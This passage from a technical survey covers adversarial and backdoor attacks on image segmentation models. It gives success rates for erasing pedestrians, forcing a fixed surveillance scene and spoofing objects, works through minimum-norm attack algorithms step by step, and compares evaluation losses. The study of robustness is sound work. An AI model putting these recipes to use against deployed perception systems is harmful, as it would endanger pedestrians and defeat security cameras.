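At $\omega = 0.9999$, each pedestrian pixel has 9,999 times the weight of a background pixel. The results below are for a budget of 10, on validation images not used in the optimisation.

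| $\omega$ | Pedestrian pixels hidden | Background pixels preserved |
|---|---|---|
| no weighting | 41% | 96% |
| 0.9 | 70% | 94% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 91% |
| 0.999 | 88% | 89% |
| 0.9999 | 92% | 86% |

Hiding more of the pedestrians also changes more of the background, so either figure alone is misleading. At the last setting, in an image where pedestrians cover 1% of the pixels, the attack changes 14% of the background, an area about 14 times as large as the pedestrians. Metzen and colleagues admit that the resulting maps look patchy and that a closer look would probably raise suspicion.

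In the same study, perturbations computed separately for each image were nearly perfect on both fractions, so the damage to the background seems to come from using one perturbation for all images. Doubling the budget to 20 raised the two fractions only to 93% and 87%, while at a budget of 2 the attack hid just 34% of pedestrian pixels. Without any adjustment, the perturbation also hid 84.5% of pedestrian pixels and preserved 79.6% of the background on CamVid, another dataset of street scenes.

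### Forcing a fixed scene

Metzen and colleagues also looked for a perturbation that makes the model output the same label map whatever is in front of the camera. For example, a burglar might want a system with a fixed surveillance camera to keep outputting the label map of an empty room. Here $S$ is the entire image, so there is no background to preserve, and the success rate is $A_t$, the share of pixels that match the chosen map.

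With an arbitrary Cityscapes map as the target, the success rate on validation images was 60.9% at a budget of 2, 80.3% at 5, 91.0% at 10 and 96.3% at 20. Some agreement with the target would probably occur without any attack, since street scenes tend to have road at the bottom and buildings at the sides. Metzen and colleagues give no figure for unperturbed images, so it is hard to judge how much the attack contributed at the smallest budget, but at 10 and 20 the match is too close for chance overlap to explain.

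Adding the perturbation to images for a different network, PSPNet, reduced its mIoU against the true maps from 75.8% to 8.8%. But the IoU between PSPNet's output and the attacker's chosen map was only 9.5%. The targeted attack therefore failed on PSPNet, even though an untargeted score would have counted it as a success.

### Target pixels with no protection for the rest

DAG, the attack from *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, takes a set of target pixels, which can cover the whole image or a single object. For each image, it randomly assigns each class a wrong one, for instance train for dog. At each target pixel that is still classified correctly, it lowers the score of the true class and raises the score of the assigned wrong class.

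DAG's loss does not include pixels outside the set, so it does nothing to preserve their labels. In the Pascal VOC experiments, the set was nominally every pixel, but according to a footnote, pixels whose true class is background were left unchanged as targets to simplify the implementation. If this means that background was both their true class and their target class, the two scores in the loss cancel, and the loss protects these pixels no more than if the set had excluded them.

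The published results give only mIoU, which fell from 65.49% to 4.09% for an FCN based on VGG16, so the effect on the background is unclear. With 21 classes including background, an mIoU of 4.09% means that the IoUs of all classes add up to about 0.86. Background could account for all of that, in which case the attack removed every object and left most of the background intact. Alternatively, background could have an IoU of 0.3 and the 20 object classes just under 0.03 each. The first case would be close to a stealthy attack on all objects, while the second would be general destruction of the segmentation.

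Maag and colleagues used DAG with narrower targets, relabeling all pedestrians or all cars as street in the target map. They applied these attacks to newer networks, including SegFormer, a transformer that reaches an mIoU of 82.25% on clean Cityscapes images.

### Objects that vanish, appear or move

Erasure is only one way to falsify a scene. Chen, Wang and Crandall (2022), in *Semantically Stealthy Adversarial Attacks against Segmentation Models*, trained a neural network that takes an image and outputs a perturbation for it, within an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 10. They tried three goals:

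- To make people vanish, they gave each person pixel the label that the model had ranked second on the clean image. This was quicker to compute than looking for suitable neighbours.
- To make people appear, they pasted a person-shaped mask from another source into the target map.
- To move people, they did both at once.

They report a manipulated rate ($A_t$), which is the share of target pixels that the attack relabels as intended, and a preserved rate ($P$) for all other pixels. Making a person appear requires the targeted version, because the attack must relabel a patch of road as a pedestrian, not just as something other than road. The table gives both rates, rounded to one decimal place, for attacks on FCN models trained on three street datasets.

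| Goal | Rate | Cityscapes | BDD100K | Mapillary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanish | manipulated | 74.7% | 66.6% | 68.4% |
| Vanish | preserved | 91.4% | 97.1% | 96.4% |
| Appear | manipulated | 91.3% | 68.7% | 78.7% |
| Appear | preserved | 92.8% | 92.5% | 88.6% |
| Move | manipulated | 67.7% | 66.5% | 56.1% |
| Move | preserved | 88.7% | 90.6% | 85.4% |

Making people appear worked better than making them vanish on all three datasets, and moving them was hardest. Chen and colleagues also say that the appearing attack damages its surroundings more, which is true for BDD100K and Mapillary but not for Cityscapes. With a perturbation network about twice the size of the model under attack, they raised the manipulated rate for vanishing on Cityscapes to over 96%. They don't report the corresponding preserved rate, so it is unclear whether the larger network made a better attack or just hid more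 pedestrians by preserving less of the background, as Metzen and colleagues did by raising $\omega$.

An attacker can also change an object's size. Assion and colleagues suggest shrinking pedestrians in the label map so that they seem farther away. They demonstrated the opposite, enlarging the pedestrians in one image with a budget of 15, but they showed the result only as a picture and measured neither fraction.

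### Regional goals since 2025

Recent work on backdoor attacks has widened the range of goals. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants altered examples in the training data so that the finished model errs when an input contains a certain trigger. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) classifies these attacks by whether the pixels are labeled as object or background before and after the attack. One of its four types turns background into other background, such as a sidewalk into drivable road, which can be dangerous even though no object appears or disappears. *ConSeg* (2025) makes the model label a victim class as a target class, and also requires the model to stay highly accurate on benign inputs. This requirement differs from $P$, which concerns the other pixels of the attacked image.

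Weighting the loss towards the region still matters, but how much depends on the network. *SwitchPatch* (2025), a study of physical patches, tested attacks with and without a mask that concentrates the loss on the victim object. In its first scenario, removing the mask reduced the success rate only from 90.3% to 87.8% for DeepLabV3, a convolutional network, but from 83.1% to 10.7% for SegFormer.

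Many newer attacks target promptable models such as the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines whatever object a user indicates with a point or a box. SAM outputs a mask without class labels, so the attacker tries to change the mask's shape. *Robust SAM* (2025) counts an attack as successful if the IoU between the masks before and after falls below 0.5 for both kinds of prompt. IoU combines the two fractions, so an attack on a 1,000-pixel mask can succeed by erasing 501 pixels, or by keeping them all and adding 1,001 others. *Vanish into Thin Air* (2025) develops a single perturbation that works across prompts and video frames against SAM2, SAM's successor. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) attacks SAM3, which also accepts text prompts.

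Other models output their answer as a coloured image. For these, *Query-Only Prompt-Agnostic Attacks on Visual In-Context Learning* (2026) defines two attacks. One pushes the foreground colours towards the background colour, so that objects fade out, and the other pushes separate objects towards a shared colour, so that they merge. Both restrict the perturbation to the foreground and a margin around it, much as Fischer and colleagues did in their second experiment.

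Some attacks have regional goals but are not scored by region. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) studies models that compare two aerial or satellite images of the same place. Its attacks include hiding real changes and exaggerating their extent, but it measures success by the relative drop in F-score, which both missed and false changes lower. *SegPAR* (Song, Go and colleagues, 2026) searches for vulnerable pixels class by class, but only to make the attack more efficient. Its stated objective is to change as many labels as possible across the whole image while altering few pixels. Against PSPNet on Cityscapes, the attack cut the mIoU from 0.793 to 0.057 by altering 3.53% of the pixels.

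## Norm-bounded attacks: fixing the budget or fixing the damage

Whichever pixels the attacker cares about, a norm-bounded attack involves two quantities, the size of the change to the image and the damage to the label map. An evaluator can fix one and measure the other. Massena and colleagues ask how bad the score can get if the attacker has a budget of $\epsilon$, and how large a budget the attacker needs to do a stated amount of damage. Most attacks and provable defences address the first question.

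### Worst-case performance and the robustness radius

Let $h$ be a score that compares the model's output $f(x')$ with the true label map $y$, where higher is better. The worst-case performance at budget $\epsilon$ is the lowest score that any image in the epsilon ball can produce:

$$h_\epsilon(x) = \min_{\|x' - x\| \le \epsilon} h\big(f(x'), y\big)$$

It can only fall or stay level as $\epsilon$ grows, because a larger ball contains every image in a smaller one.

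The robustness radius answers the second question. In Massena and colleagues' general form, a function $\kappa$ takes the score and returns 1 if the damage is sufficient and 0 if it is not:

$$R_\kappa(x) = \inf\{\, \epsilon : \text{some } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\| \le \epsilon \text{ has } \kappa\big(h(f(x'), y)\big) = 1 \,\}$$

With pixel accuracy as $h$, this gives the radii for the existence, fractional and all-pixel criteria. Massena and colleagues also apply it to the share of a polyp's pixels that a model misses in endoscopy images. In their paper, the threshold $\gamma$ sometimes means the accuracy that remains and sometimes the share of pixels that are wrong. Here $\theta$ always means the share that are wrong.

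### One curve, read in two directions

For the fractional criterion, an answer to one question is also an answer to the other. Write $\text{acc}_\epsilon(x)$ for the worst-case pixel accuracy, and count an attack as successful if at least a share $\theta$ of the pixels is wrong. Then

$$R_\theta(x) \le \epsilon \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \text{acc}_\epsilon(x) \le 1 - \theta$$

If the worst-case accuracy is at most $1-\theta$, some image in the ball has enough wrong pixels, so the radius is at most $\epsilon$. Conversely, if the radius is smaller than $\epsilon$, the ball contains an image that meets the criterion, so the worst-case accuracy is at most $1-\theta$. The converse also holds when the radius equals $\epsilon$ exactly, provided that the model's scores change continuously with the image and the evaluator counts a tie between the true class and another class as an error. Under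 a different rule for ties, the equivalence can fail at that single value of $\epsilon$.

Suppose the worst-case accuracy of a model on one image is as follows, with budgets on the 0–255 scale.

| Budget | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case accuracy | 96% | 70% | 45% | 12% | 1% |

An evaluator who fixes the budget at 1 reports an accuracy of 45%. One who fixes the damage at $\theta = 0.5$ looks for the radius at which accuracy falls to 50%, which is more than 0.5 and at most 1. For $\theta = 0.99$, the radius is more than 2 and at most 4. Both results can be read from the whole curve, but a single point gives little information about the rest. An evaluator who knows only the 45% can tell that the radius is at most 1 for $\theta$ up to 0.55 and above 1 for higher $\theta$, but not how far it is from 1.

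The equivalence holds for each image separately. Over a test set, the share of images with $R_\theta \le \epsilon$ equals the share with $\text{acc}_\epsilon \le 1-\theta$, which is the success rate of a perfect attack at budget $\epsilon$. Average accuracy does not determine this rate. If the average is 48%, every image may be at 48%, or half the images may be at 0% and half at 96%. With $\theta = 0.5$, the success rate is 100% in the first case and 50% in the second.

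The ranking of two models can also reverse along the curve, which a comparison at one budget would miss. Halmosi and Jelasity compared two PSPNet models trained only on attacked images. One was trained with PGD and the other with an attack that also disturbed the network's internal features. Most images needed a larger perturbation to reach 99% pixel error on the PGD-trained model than on the other. But the PGD-trained model also had more images that a very small perturbation could ruin, so the other model did better at perturbations below 0.015 on the 0–1 scale (about 4 on the 0–255 scale).

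Nobody can compute the exact curve for a realistic network. An attack finds a particular image. The network's accuracy on that image is an upper bound on the worst-case accuracy, and the image's distance from the original is an upper bound on the smallest radius that causes that much damage. A certificate gives a lower bound on one or the other.

### A minimum-norm attack, step by step

The equivalence suggests estimating the radius by running a fixed-budget attack repeatedly to narrow down the smallest budget at which it succeeds. Rony and colleagues tried this with PGD, using 13 rounds of binary search with 40 steps each. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the search found no successful perturbation of any size for at least half of the images on three of the four ordinarily trained Cityscapes models. One possible reason is that the attack can keep increasing cross-entropy on pixels that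 are already misclassified, so it may never change the last few percent. The search did much better with a loss that limits the gain from already misclassified pixels.

Their own attack, ALMA prox, minimises the size of the perturbation directly. In its ideal form, the problem is

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_\infty \quad \text{subject to} \quad m_i(x+\delta) \ne y_i \ \text{ for every scored pixel } i$$

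with all colour values of $x + \delta$ staying between 0 and 1. A classifier imposes a single condition of this kind, and some attacks on classifiers find the right weight for it by trial and error. That is not feasible for the more than two million conditions in a full-size Cityscapes image.

ALMA prox first replaces each yes-or-no condition with a margin that has a gradient. Let $z_k$ be the scores at pixel $i$, $y$ the true class there, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ the highest and third-highest scores. The margin is

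$$g_i = \frac{z_y - \max_{k \ne y} z_k}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

The margin is positive when the predicted label is correct and negative when it is wrong. If road is the true class and scores 5.1, while pavement scores 5.0 and car 3.1, the margin is 0.1/2 = 0.05. Raising pavement to 5.2 changes the margin to −0.1/2.1, or about −0.05. Because the margin is divided by the difference between the highest and third-highest scores, multiplying all scores by a positive constant does not change it.

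The attack then turns the margins into penalties, using a technique known as an augmented Lagrangian. Each pixel has its own penalty $P$, which grows with the margin, and its own multiplier $\mu_i$, which sets how much the penalty counts. The attack adjusts the multipliers as it runs, so that pixels whose labels stay correct gain weight and pixels that are already wrong lose it. At iteration $t$, it works on the objective

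$$\|\delta\|_\infty + \sum_{i \in M_t} P(w\, g_i;\, \mu_i, \rho_i)$$

where $\rho_i$ controls the shape of the penalty and $M_t$ is the set of pixels that count at that iteration. The factor $w$ is common to all pixels. The attack increases it while fewer than 99% of pixels are wrong and decreases it once they reach that level, which leaves more room to shrink the perturbation.

The attack uses the set $M_t$ to exclude the most resistant pixels. The set starts with all scored pixels, and the attack then removes a growing percentage of them, largest margins first, reaching 1% at the last iteration. It chooses the set again at each iteration, so an excluded pixel can return. Masking keeps the multipliers of these pixels from growing without bound, but in a test on one Cityscapes model it changed the size of the perturbation only slightly.

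Shrinking the $\ell_\infty$ norm needs a separate step, because the norm depends only on the largest entries of the perturbation and its gradient ignores the rest. Each iteration therefore takes a gradient step on the penalties alone, and then replaces the resulting $\delta$ with the solution of a small problem:

$$\text{prox}(\delta) = \arg\min_p \ \tfrac{1}{2}\|p - \delta\|_2^2 + \lambda \|p\|_\infty$$

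This proximal step looks for a perturbation that is close to $\delta$ but has a smaller maximum absolute value, and the step size $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between the two. The solution clips every entry to the range from $-\beta$ to $\beta$, where the attack finds $\beta$ with a short numerical search. Ignoring the limits on colour values, $\beta$ is normally the level at which the total amount clipped equals $\lambda$. For example, if the entries are 3, −2 and 1 and $\lambda = 2$, then $\beta$ is 1.5 and the entries become 1.5, −1.5 and 1. The full algorithm also weights the entries according to recent gradients.

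Rony and colleagues ran the attack for 500 iterations, which took about 162 seconds per full-size Cityscapes image on DeepLabV3+, a convolutional network.

### The perturbations it found

The table gives the median and average $\ell_\infty$ norms on the 0–255 scale. An attack succeeds if at least 99% of pixels are wrong or, for targeted attacks, if at least 99% get the chosen label. For Pascal VOC, the target was background at every pixel. For Cityscapes, it was a smoothed map of the most common label at each position in the training set. DDC-AT is a published version of DeepLabV3 whose training batches were half clean and half attacked. The other models had ordinary training.

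| Dataset | Model | Untargeted: median / average | Targeted: median / average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | DeepLabV3+ ResNet-50 | 0.32 / 0.34 | 0.25 / 0.26 |
| Pascal VOC | DeepLabV3+ ResNet-101 | 0.37 / 0.41 | 0.29 / 0.30 |
| Pascal VOC | FCN HRNetV2 | 0.51 / 0.56 | 0.32 / 0.34 |
| Pascal VOC | DDC-AT | 0.78 / 2.17 | 0.52 / 0.54 |
| Cityscapes | DeepLabV3+ ResNet-50 | 0.24 / 0.26 | 1.15 / 1.17 |
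| Cityscapes | FCN HRNetV2 | 0.40 / 0.41 | 1.11 / 1.12 |
| Cityscapes | SegFormer B0 | 0.26 / 0.26 | 0.70 / 0.70 |
| Cityscapes | SegFormer B3 | 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| Cityscapes | DDC-AT | 0.81 / 1.01 | 3.64 / 3.92 |

Rony and colleagues say that their untargeted perturbations average less than 1/255 for all models on Cityscapes. This holds for the four ordinarily trained models, but the average for DDC-AT is 1.01/255. DDC-AT also received Cityscapes images at half the width and height, so its training may not fully explain its larger norms.

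Because of the target maps used, the targeted attack is easier than the untargeted one on Pascal VOC but harder on Cityscapes. Background is the most common class on Pascal VOC, so a targeted attack only has to remove the objects, while an untargeted one has to turn all the background into something else. On Cityscapes, the targeted attack has to produce a plausible street in nearly every detail, and its average perturbation was two to four and a half times as large as the untargeted attack's.

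The estimated radius depends heavily on the attack. On DeepLabV3+ with Cityscapes images, DAG needed an average of 7.51/255 at the better of two step sizes, and the binary search with PGD needed 24.23/255 with its more suitable loss. ALMA prox needed 0.26/255 for the same model and criterion. These averages also include failures, because Rony and colleagues assign a norm of 255/255 to each image on which an attack fails. FMN, a minimum-norm attack that they adapted from classification, had a median of 1.97/255 but an average of 96.57/255, because it failed on about 35% of the images.

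Rony and colleagues concluded from these results that earlier work had greatly overestimated robustness. Their attack cut the mIoU of DeepLabV3+ to 2.1% within a norm of 0.55/255. By their account, the figures from Arnab and colleagues were around 50% for a budget of 1/255. The networks were different, so the attack may not account for the whole gap.

Rounding to 8-bit values would undo many of these perturbations, as it would at the smallest budget Arnab and colleagues tested. Those it would undo include a perturbation of average size for any of the four ordinarily trained Cityscapes models. Rony and colleagues acknowledge that neither their attack nor those they compared it with produce valid 8-bit images. An attacker who has to supply an ordinary image file cannot make a change smaller than 1/255, and the table does not show how much damage that attacker could do.

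### Clipping a minimum-norm attack

Evaluators sometimes use a minimum-norm attack in a test with a fixed budget. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, tested ten attacks at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, including the minimum-norm attack ALMA prox. When ALMA prox returned a perturbation larger than the budget, they scaled the whole perturbation down to fit. For example, they would divide every value in a perturbation with a norm of 24/255 by three.

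The table shows pixel accuracy for DeepLabV3 models on Cityscapes. For each image, the last column takes the lowest accuracy across the ten attacks.

| Training | Clean | Clipped ALMA prox | All ten attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.08% | 0.83% | 0.00% |
| DDC-AT (half the batch attacked) | 92.78% | 0.87% | 0.04% |
| PGD, all images attacked | 84.69% | 82.38% | 48.38% |
| SegPGD, all images attacked | 84.04% | 82.05% | 68.76% |

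For the model trained on PGD attacks, clipped ALMA prox lowers accuracy by only 2.3 points, while the ten attacks together lower it by 36.3. The clipped attack is weak because ALMA prox looks for a perturbation that makes 99% of pixels wrong, and if the smallest one it finds is larger than 8/255, it never searches for the most damaging perturbation within 8/255. Even if 8/255 is below the radius for $\theta = 0.99$, the equivalence implies only that the worst-case accuracy is above 1%, which is consistent with both 82% and 48%.

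Clipping does not change a perturbation that is already within the budget, but the attack then leaves part of the budget unused. This explains why ALMA prox left the ordinary model with an accuracy of 0.83% instead of zero. It had reached its target of 99% wrong pixels, so it did not use the rest of the budget on the remaining 1%.

Testing at 8/255 also hides how small a perturbation can break the weaker models, so Halmosi and colleagues also plot the norms before clipping. These norms show that DDC-AT and a model trained on half-attacked SegPGD batches resist perturbations below 0.5/255 but still fail under perturbations smaller than one colour level (1/255). At 8/255, both have practically zero accuracy, like the ordinary model.

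The 2024 results also revise Halmosi and Jelasity's 2023 finding that ALMA prox could not reach 99% error on many images for a PSPNet version of DDC-AT. In the later tests, the attack left a PSPNet version with 0.95% accuracy, so it must have succeeded on nearly all images. The 2023 study processed images in separate blocks, whereas the 2024 study shrank each image and attacked it whole, which may explain the difference.

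A clipped perturbation is still a valid attack, and it does no harm when the evaluator runs several attacks and takes the best result for each image. Used alone, it can make a model look far more robust than it is. An evaluator who wants to fix the budget needs an attack that maximises damage within it, or has to rerun the minimum-norm attack with lower values of $\theta$.

### What epsilon means for a whole image

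Budgets are even harder to compare when the norms differ. Massena and colleagues evaluate their provable defence on 1024 × 1024 Cityscapes images, with $\ell_2$ budgets of 0.1 and 0.17. For most kinds of change, an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.17 is much smaller than the common $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, even though 8/255 is only about 0.031.

For an image with $n$ colour values, the norms satisfy

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \;\le\; \|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{n}\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

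A colour image of 1024 × 1024 pixels has 3,145,728 values, and the square root of this number is about 1,774. An attacker who spreads an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.17 evenly can therefore change each value by 0.17/1,774, or about 0.024/255. An attacker who uses the full $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 at every value produces a change with an $\ell_2$ norm of about 56, over 300 times as large as 0.17.

| Change to the image | $\ell_\infty$ norm | $\ell_2$ norm |
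|---|---|---|
| Every value by 0.024/255 | 0.024/255 | 0.17 |
| 1,879 values by 1/255 | 1/255 | 0.17 |
| 29 values by 8/255 | 8/255 | 0.17 |
| One value by 43/255 | 43/255 | 0.17 |
| Every value by 8/255 | 8/255 | 56 |

With an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.17, an attacker can change 29 values by 8/255, which is fewer than ten full pixels out of about a million. But the $\ell_2$ ball contains images that the $\ell_\infty$ ball excludes, such as one with a single value changed by 43/255. Neither ball contains the other, so robustness in one does not imply robustness in the other.

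Robustness results in one norm carry over to the other only at much smaller budgets. The largest $\ell_\infty$ ball that is sure to fit inside an $\ell_2$ ball of radius 0.17 has a radius of 0.024/255, less than a tenth of the 0.26/255 at which ALMA prox ruined the average Cityscapes image for DeepLabV3+. Conversely, a model that withstands every $\ell_\infty$ perturbation up to 8/255 also withstands every $\ell_2$ perturbation up to 0.031, but may fail at 0.17.

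The meaning of an $\ell_2$ budget also depends on image size. Massena and colleagues use a budget of 0.1 both for Cityscapes and for a dataset of pet photographs at 128 × 128 pixels. If the attacker spreads the change evenly, this budget allows about 0.115/255 per value in a pet photograph but only 0.014/255 in a Cityscapes image. But it allows the same change in both if the attacker concentrates it on a few pixels. No single conversion factor therefore makes the budgets equivalent, and a fair comparison of two models requires attacks under the same norm on images of the same size.

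## Scoring a model under norm-bounded attack

A model's score under an attack is only an upper bound on its worst-case performance, and the bound can be very loose. The table shows this for DDC-AT, the model trained on half-attacked batches. It lists the mIoU of the PSPNet version on Pascal VOC, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Steps | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 75.9% |
| PGD | 10 | 28.5% |
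| PGD | 20 | 19.0% |
| PGD | 40 | 14.3% |
| PGD | 100 | 10.5% |
| CosPGD | 300 | 3.2% |
| SegPGD | 300 | 1.3% |
| SEA (three attacks) | 3 × 300 | 0.0% |

The clean and PGD scores come from *SegPGD*. The other three come from Croce and colleagues, who cropped the images differently, so the two groups are not strictly comparable. Still, an evaluator who stopped the attack after ten steps would have credited the model with more than a third of its clean score, when its true score under attack was practically zero.

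### Pixels that are already wrong

Much of the problem lies in the loss. PGD usually maximises the cross-entropy summed over all pixels. At one pixel with class scores $u_k$, the model's probability for class $k$ is $p_k = e^{u_k} / \sum_j e^{u_j}$, and the cross-entropy is $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the true class. Its gradient with respect to the scores is $p_k$ for each wrong class and $p_y - 1$ for the true class. For $K$ classes, Croce and colleagues bound the length of this gradient:

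$$\frac{K}{K-1}(1-p_y)^2 \;\le\; \|\nabla_u L\|_2^2 \;\le\; (1-p_y)^2 + (1-p_y)$$

The squared length is $(1-p_y)^2$ plus the sum of the squares of the wrong classes' probabilities, and those probabilities add up to $1-p_y$. The sum of squares is smallest when the wrong classes are equally probable, which gives the left side, and it never exceeds $1-p_y$, which gives the right side. Both sides grow as $p_y$ falls, so the most badly wrong pixels have the largest gradients.

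If a single rival class takes all the remaining probability, the gradient's length is $\sqrt{2}\,(1-p_y)$. A pixel that the model labels correctly with 99% confidence then has a gradient of length 0.014, while a pixel whose true class gets 1% has one of length 1.40, or 99 times as much. For each colour value in the image, PGD adds up the contributions of all the pixels and steps in the direction of the total. If the pixels' scores respond about equally to that colour value, one such misclassified pixel can outweigh 98 confidently correct ones whose contributions have the opposite sign.

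In segmentation, the attack keeps raising the loss at pixels that are already misclassified, where further increases gain nothing. Image classification doesn't have this problem because the attack is over once the single label is wrong. *SegPGD* tracked the loss from correctly classified and misclassified pixels separately during attacks on an adversarially trained PSPNet and found that the misclassified pixels dominated the total.

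### Changing the weights

The proposed remedies all change how much each pixel counts. SegPGD multiplies the loss by $1-\lambda$ at correct pixels and by $\lambda$ at wrong ones. At step $t$ of $T$,

$$\lambda(t) = \frac{t-1}{2T}$$

The attack therefore starts by counting only the correctly classified pixels and ends by weighting correctly classified and misclassified pixels almost equally. Keeping $\lambda$ at zero throughout works less well, because the misclassified pixels that the attack ignores can return to their correct labels.

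According to *TsallisPGD* (Matyasko, Lou and colleagues, 2026), CosPGD multiplies each pixel's cross-entropy by the cosine similarity between the model's original and attacked outputs. This gives more weight to pixels where the model is still confident.

Croce and colleagues proposed three losses. Masked cross-entropy drops every wrong pixel from the sum. A balanced version also divides each remaining pixel's loss by the number of training pixels of its class, which directs the attack at mIoU rather than accuracy. Masking makes the loss jump whenever a pixel changes sides, and pixels near the boundary can oscillate between right and wrong. The third loss, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the predicted probabilities and the true label, avoids this by reducing the weight smoothly. It depends only on $p_y$:

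$$L_{JS} = \log 2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(p_y \log p_y - (1+p_y)\log(1+p_y)\big)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence cannot exceed $\log 2$, and its gradient vanishes as $p_y$ approaches zero. The vanishing gradient is useful for attacking but bad for training, since a model would learn almost nothing from the pixels it gets most wrong. Croce and colleagues tried their new losses in adversarial training and saw no improvement over cross-entropy.

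TsallisPGD uses a family of losses with an adjustable parameter $q$:

$$L_q = \frac{1 - p_y^{\,1-q}}{1-q}$$

As $q$ approaches 1, this loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. Matyasko and colleagues show that the gradient of this loss is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p_y^{\,1-q}$. For any loss $L$ that depends only on $p_y$, the same calculation gives the multiplier $-p_y L'(p_y)$. For the Jensen-Shannon loss, the multiplier is $\tfrac{1}{2} p_y \log\frac{1+p_y}{p_y}$.

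These multipliers let us compare the losses directly. The table shows the length of a pixel's gradient relative to that of a pixel with $p_y = 0.6$, assuming a single rival class takes the remaining probability. The first two columns therefore show correctly classified pixels and the last two show misclassified ones.

| Loss | $p_y = 0.99$ | $p_y = 0.6$ | $p_y = 0.4$ | $p_y = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
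| Cross-entropy | 0.025 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| SegPGD, first step | 0.025 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| SegPGD, halfway | 0.025 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0.025 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.029 | 1 | 1.3 | 0.19 |
| Tsallis, $q = 0$ | 0.041 | 1 | 1 | 0.041 |
| Tsallis, $q = -2$ | 0.11 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.00001 |

By the halfway point of the attack, SegPGD again gives a badly misclassified pixel 33 times the influence of a confidently correct one. The Jensen-Shannon loss keeps a strong gradient at pixels that have only just become wrong, which helps stop them from becoming correct again. Confidently correct pixels have little influence under any of the losses, though their influence is greatest under the Tsallis loss with $q = -2$.

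Under this loss, the gradient is largest at $p_y = (1-q)/(2-q)$, which is 0.75 for $q = -2$ and 0.5 for $q = 0$. Matyasko and colleagues found that no single value of $q$ was best for every model and budget, so they compared six schedules on validation images and chose the one that raises $q$ steadily from −2 to 1. With this schedule, the attack first concentrates on confidently correct pixels and ends up using ordinary cross-entropy.

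### The loss and the optimiser

An attack also needs a good way to search for a high loss. Croce and colleagues noticed that attacks sometimes got stuck at the intended budget but succeeded at larger ones, so they run the first 90 of 300 steps with twice the intended budget, the next 90 with 1.5 times, and the last 120 with the intended budget itself. Each stage starts from the previous result, projected into the smaller ball. All stages use APGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size. Their Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) runs this procedure once for each of their three losses and keeps the most damaging results.

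Matyasko and colleagues gave every attack they compared the same optimiser and the same staged budget. The table shows the accuracy and mIoU that remained at 8/255 for one Pascal VOC model in both studies. The model is a UPerNet with a ConvNeXt-T backbone, trained with PIR-AT, a form of adversarial training.

| Attack | Croce and colleagues: accuracy / mIoU | Matyasko and colleagues: accuracy / mIoU |
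|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | not tested | 77.2% / 45.8% |
| CosPGD | 77.8% / 47.3% | 73.1% / 40.1% |
| SegPGD | 74.2% / 41.4% | 73.0% / 39.1% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 73.9% / 41.3% | 74.0% / 41.5% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 74.0% / 40.6% | 73.8% / 40.4% |
| Balanced masked cross-entropy | 77.4% / 38.4% | not tested |
| TsallisPGD | not tested | 72.8% / 39.0% |
| SEA | 71.7% / 34.6% | not tested |

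The two studies report similar results for the Jensen-Shannon and masked losses. CosPGD looks much weaker in the first study, but it beats both losses when all three use the same optimiser. Part of the advantage that Croce and colleagues reported for their losses therefore probably came from the optimiser.

The balanced loss was among the weakest single attacks by accuracy in the first study and the strongest by mIoU. An evaluator who wants the lowest mIoU needs an attack that puts more weight on rare classes.

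TsallisPGD has the best average rank among six attacks over 21 combinations of dataset, model and budget. Its average rank is 1.38 for accuracy, ahead of masked cross-entropy at 2.43, and 1.57 for mIoU, ahead of CosPGD at 2.57. Plain cross-entropy comes last on both, at 5.95 and 5.86. The ranks exaggerate the differences, since TsallisPGD beats SegPGD by only 0.2 points of accuracy in the table. TsallisPGD also loses in some settings, such as against DDC-AT on Cityscapes at 1/255, where it left 4.1% accuracy and masked cross-entropy left 2.7%. Matyasko and colleagues did not run SEA, which leaves the PIR-AT model with lower scores than TsallisPGD does but uses three times as many steps.

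Cross-entropy is not always the weakest choice. Halmosi and colleagues combined it with the Adam optimiser, and this was the strongest of their ten attacks on a DeepLabV3 model trained only on SegPGD images, ahead of the masked and Jensen-Shannon losses. On ordinary models, the best single attack usually minimised the cosine similarity between the class scores and the true labels. They conclude that an evaluation needs several different attacks, because the best one varies from model to model.

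### The claim of inherent robustness

Weak attacks had earlier led researchers to believe that some ordinary segmentation models were robust. In 2018, Arnab and colleagues recommended networks such as Deeplab v2 for safety-critical applications "due to their inherent robustness". Deeplab v2 processes each image at several scales and has residual connections, which let a layer's input bypass the layer. After a single FGSM step with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, its multiscale version kept 53.1% of its clean IoU. After a ten-step attack with the same budget towards the class the model considered least likely, it kept 21.5%.

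The same study showed that such measurements can overstate robustness. CRF-RNN is the FCN-8s network with an added conditional random field, which encourages similar neighbouring pixels to take the same label. It seemed much more robust than FCN-8s to untargeted attacks, but perturbations computed on FCN-8s damaged it more than those computed on CRF-RNN itself. Arnab and colleagues attributed this to gradient masking, in which damaging perturbations exist but the model's gradients are uninformative to the attacker. The conditional random field made predictions more confident, raising the average top probability from 95.2% to 99.1%, which made the loss and its gradient smaller.

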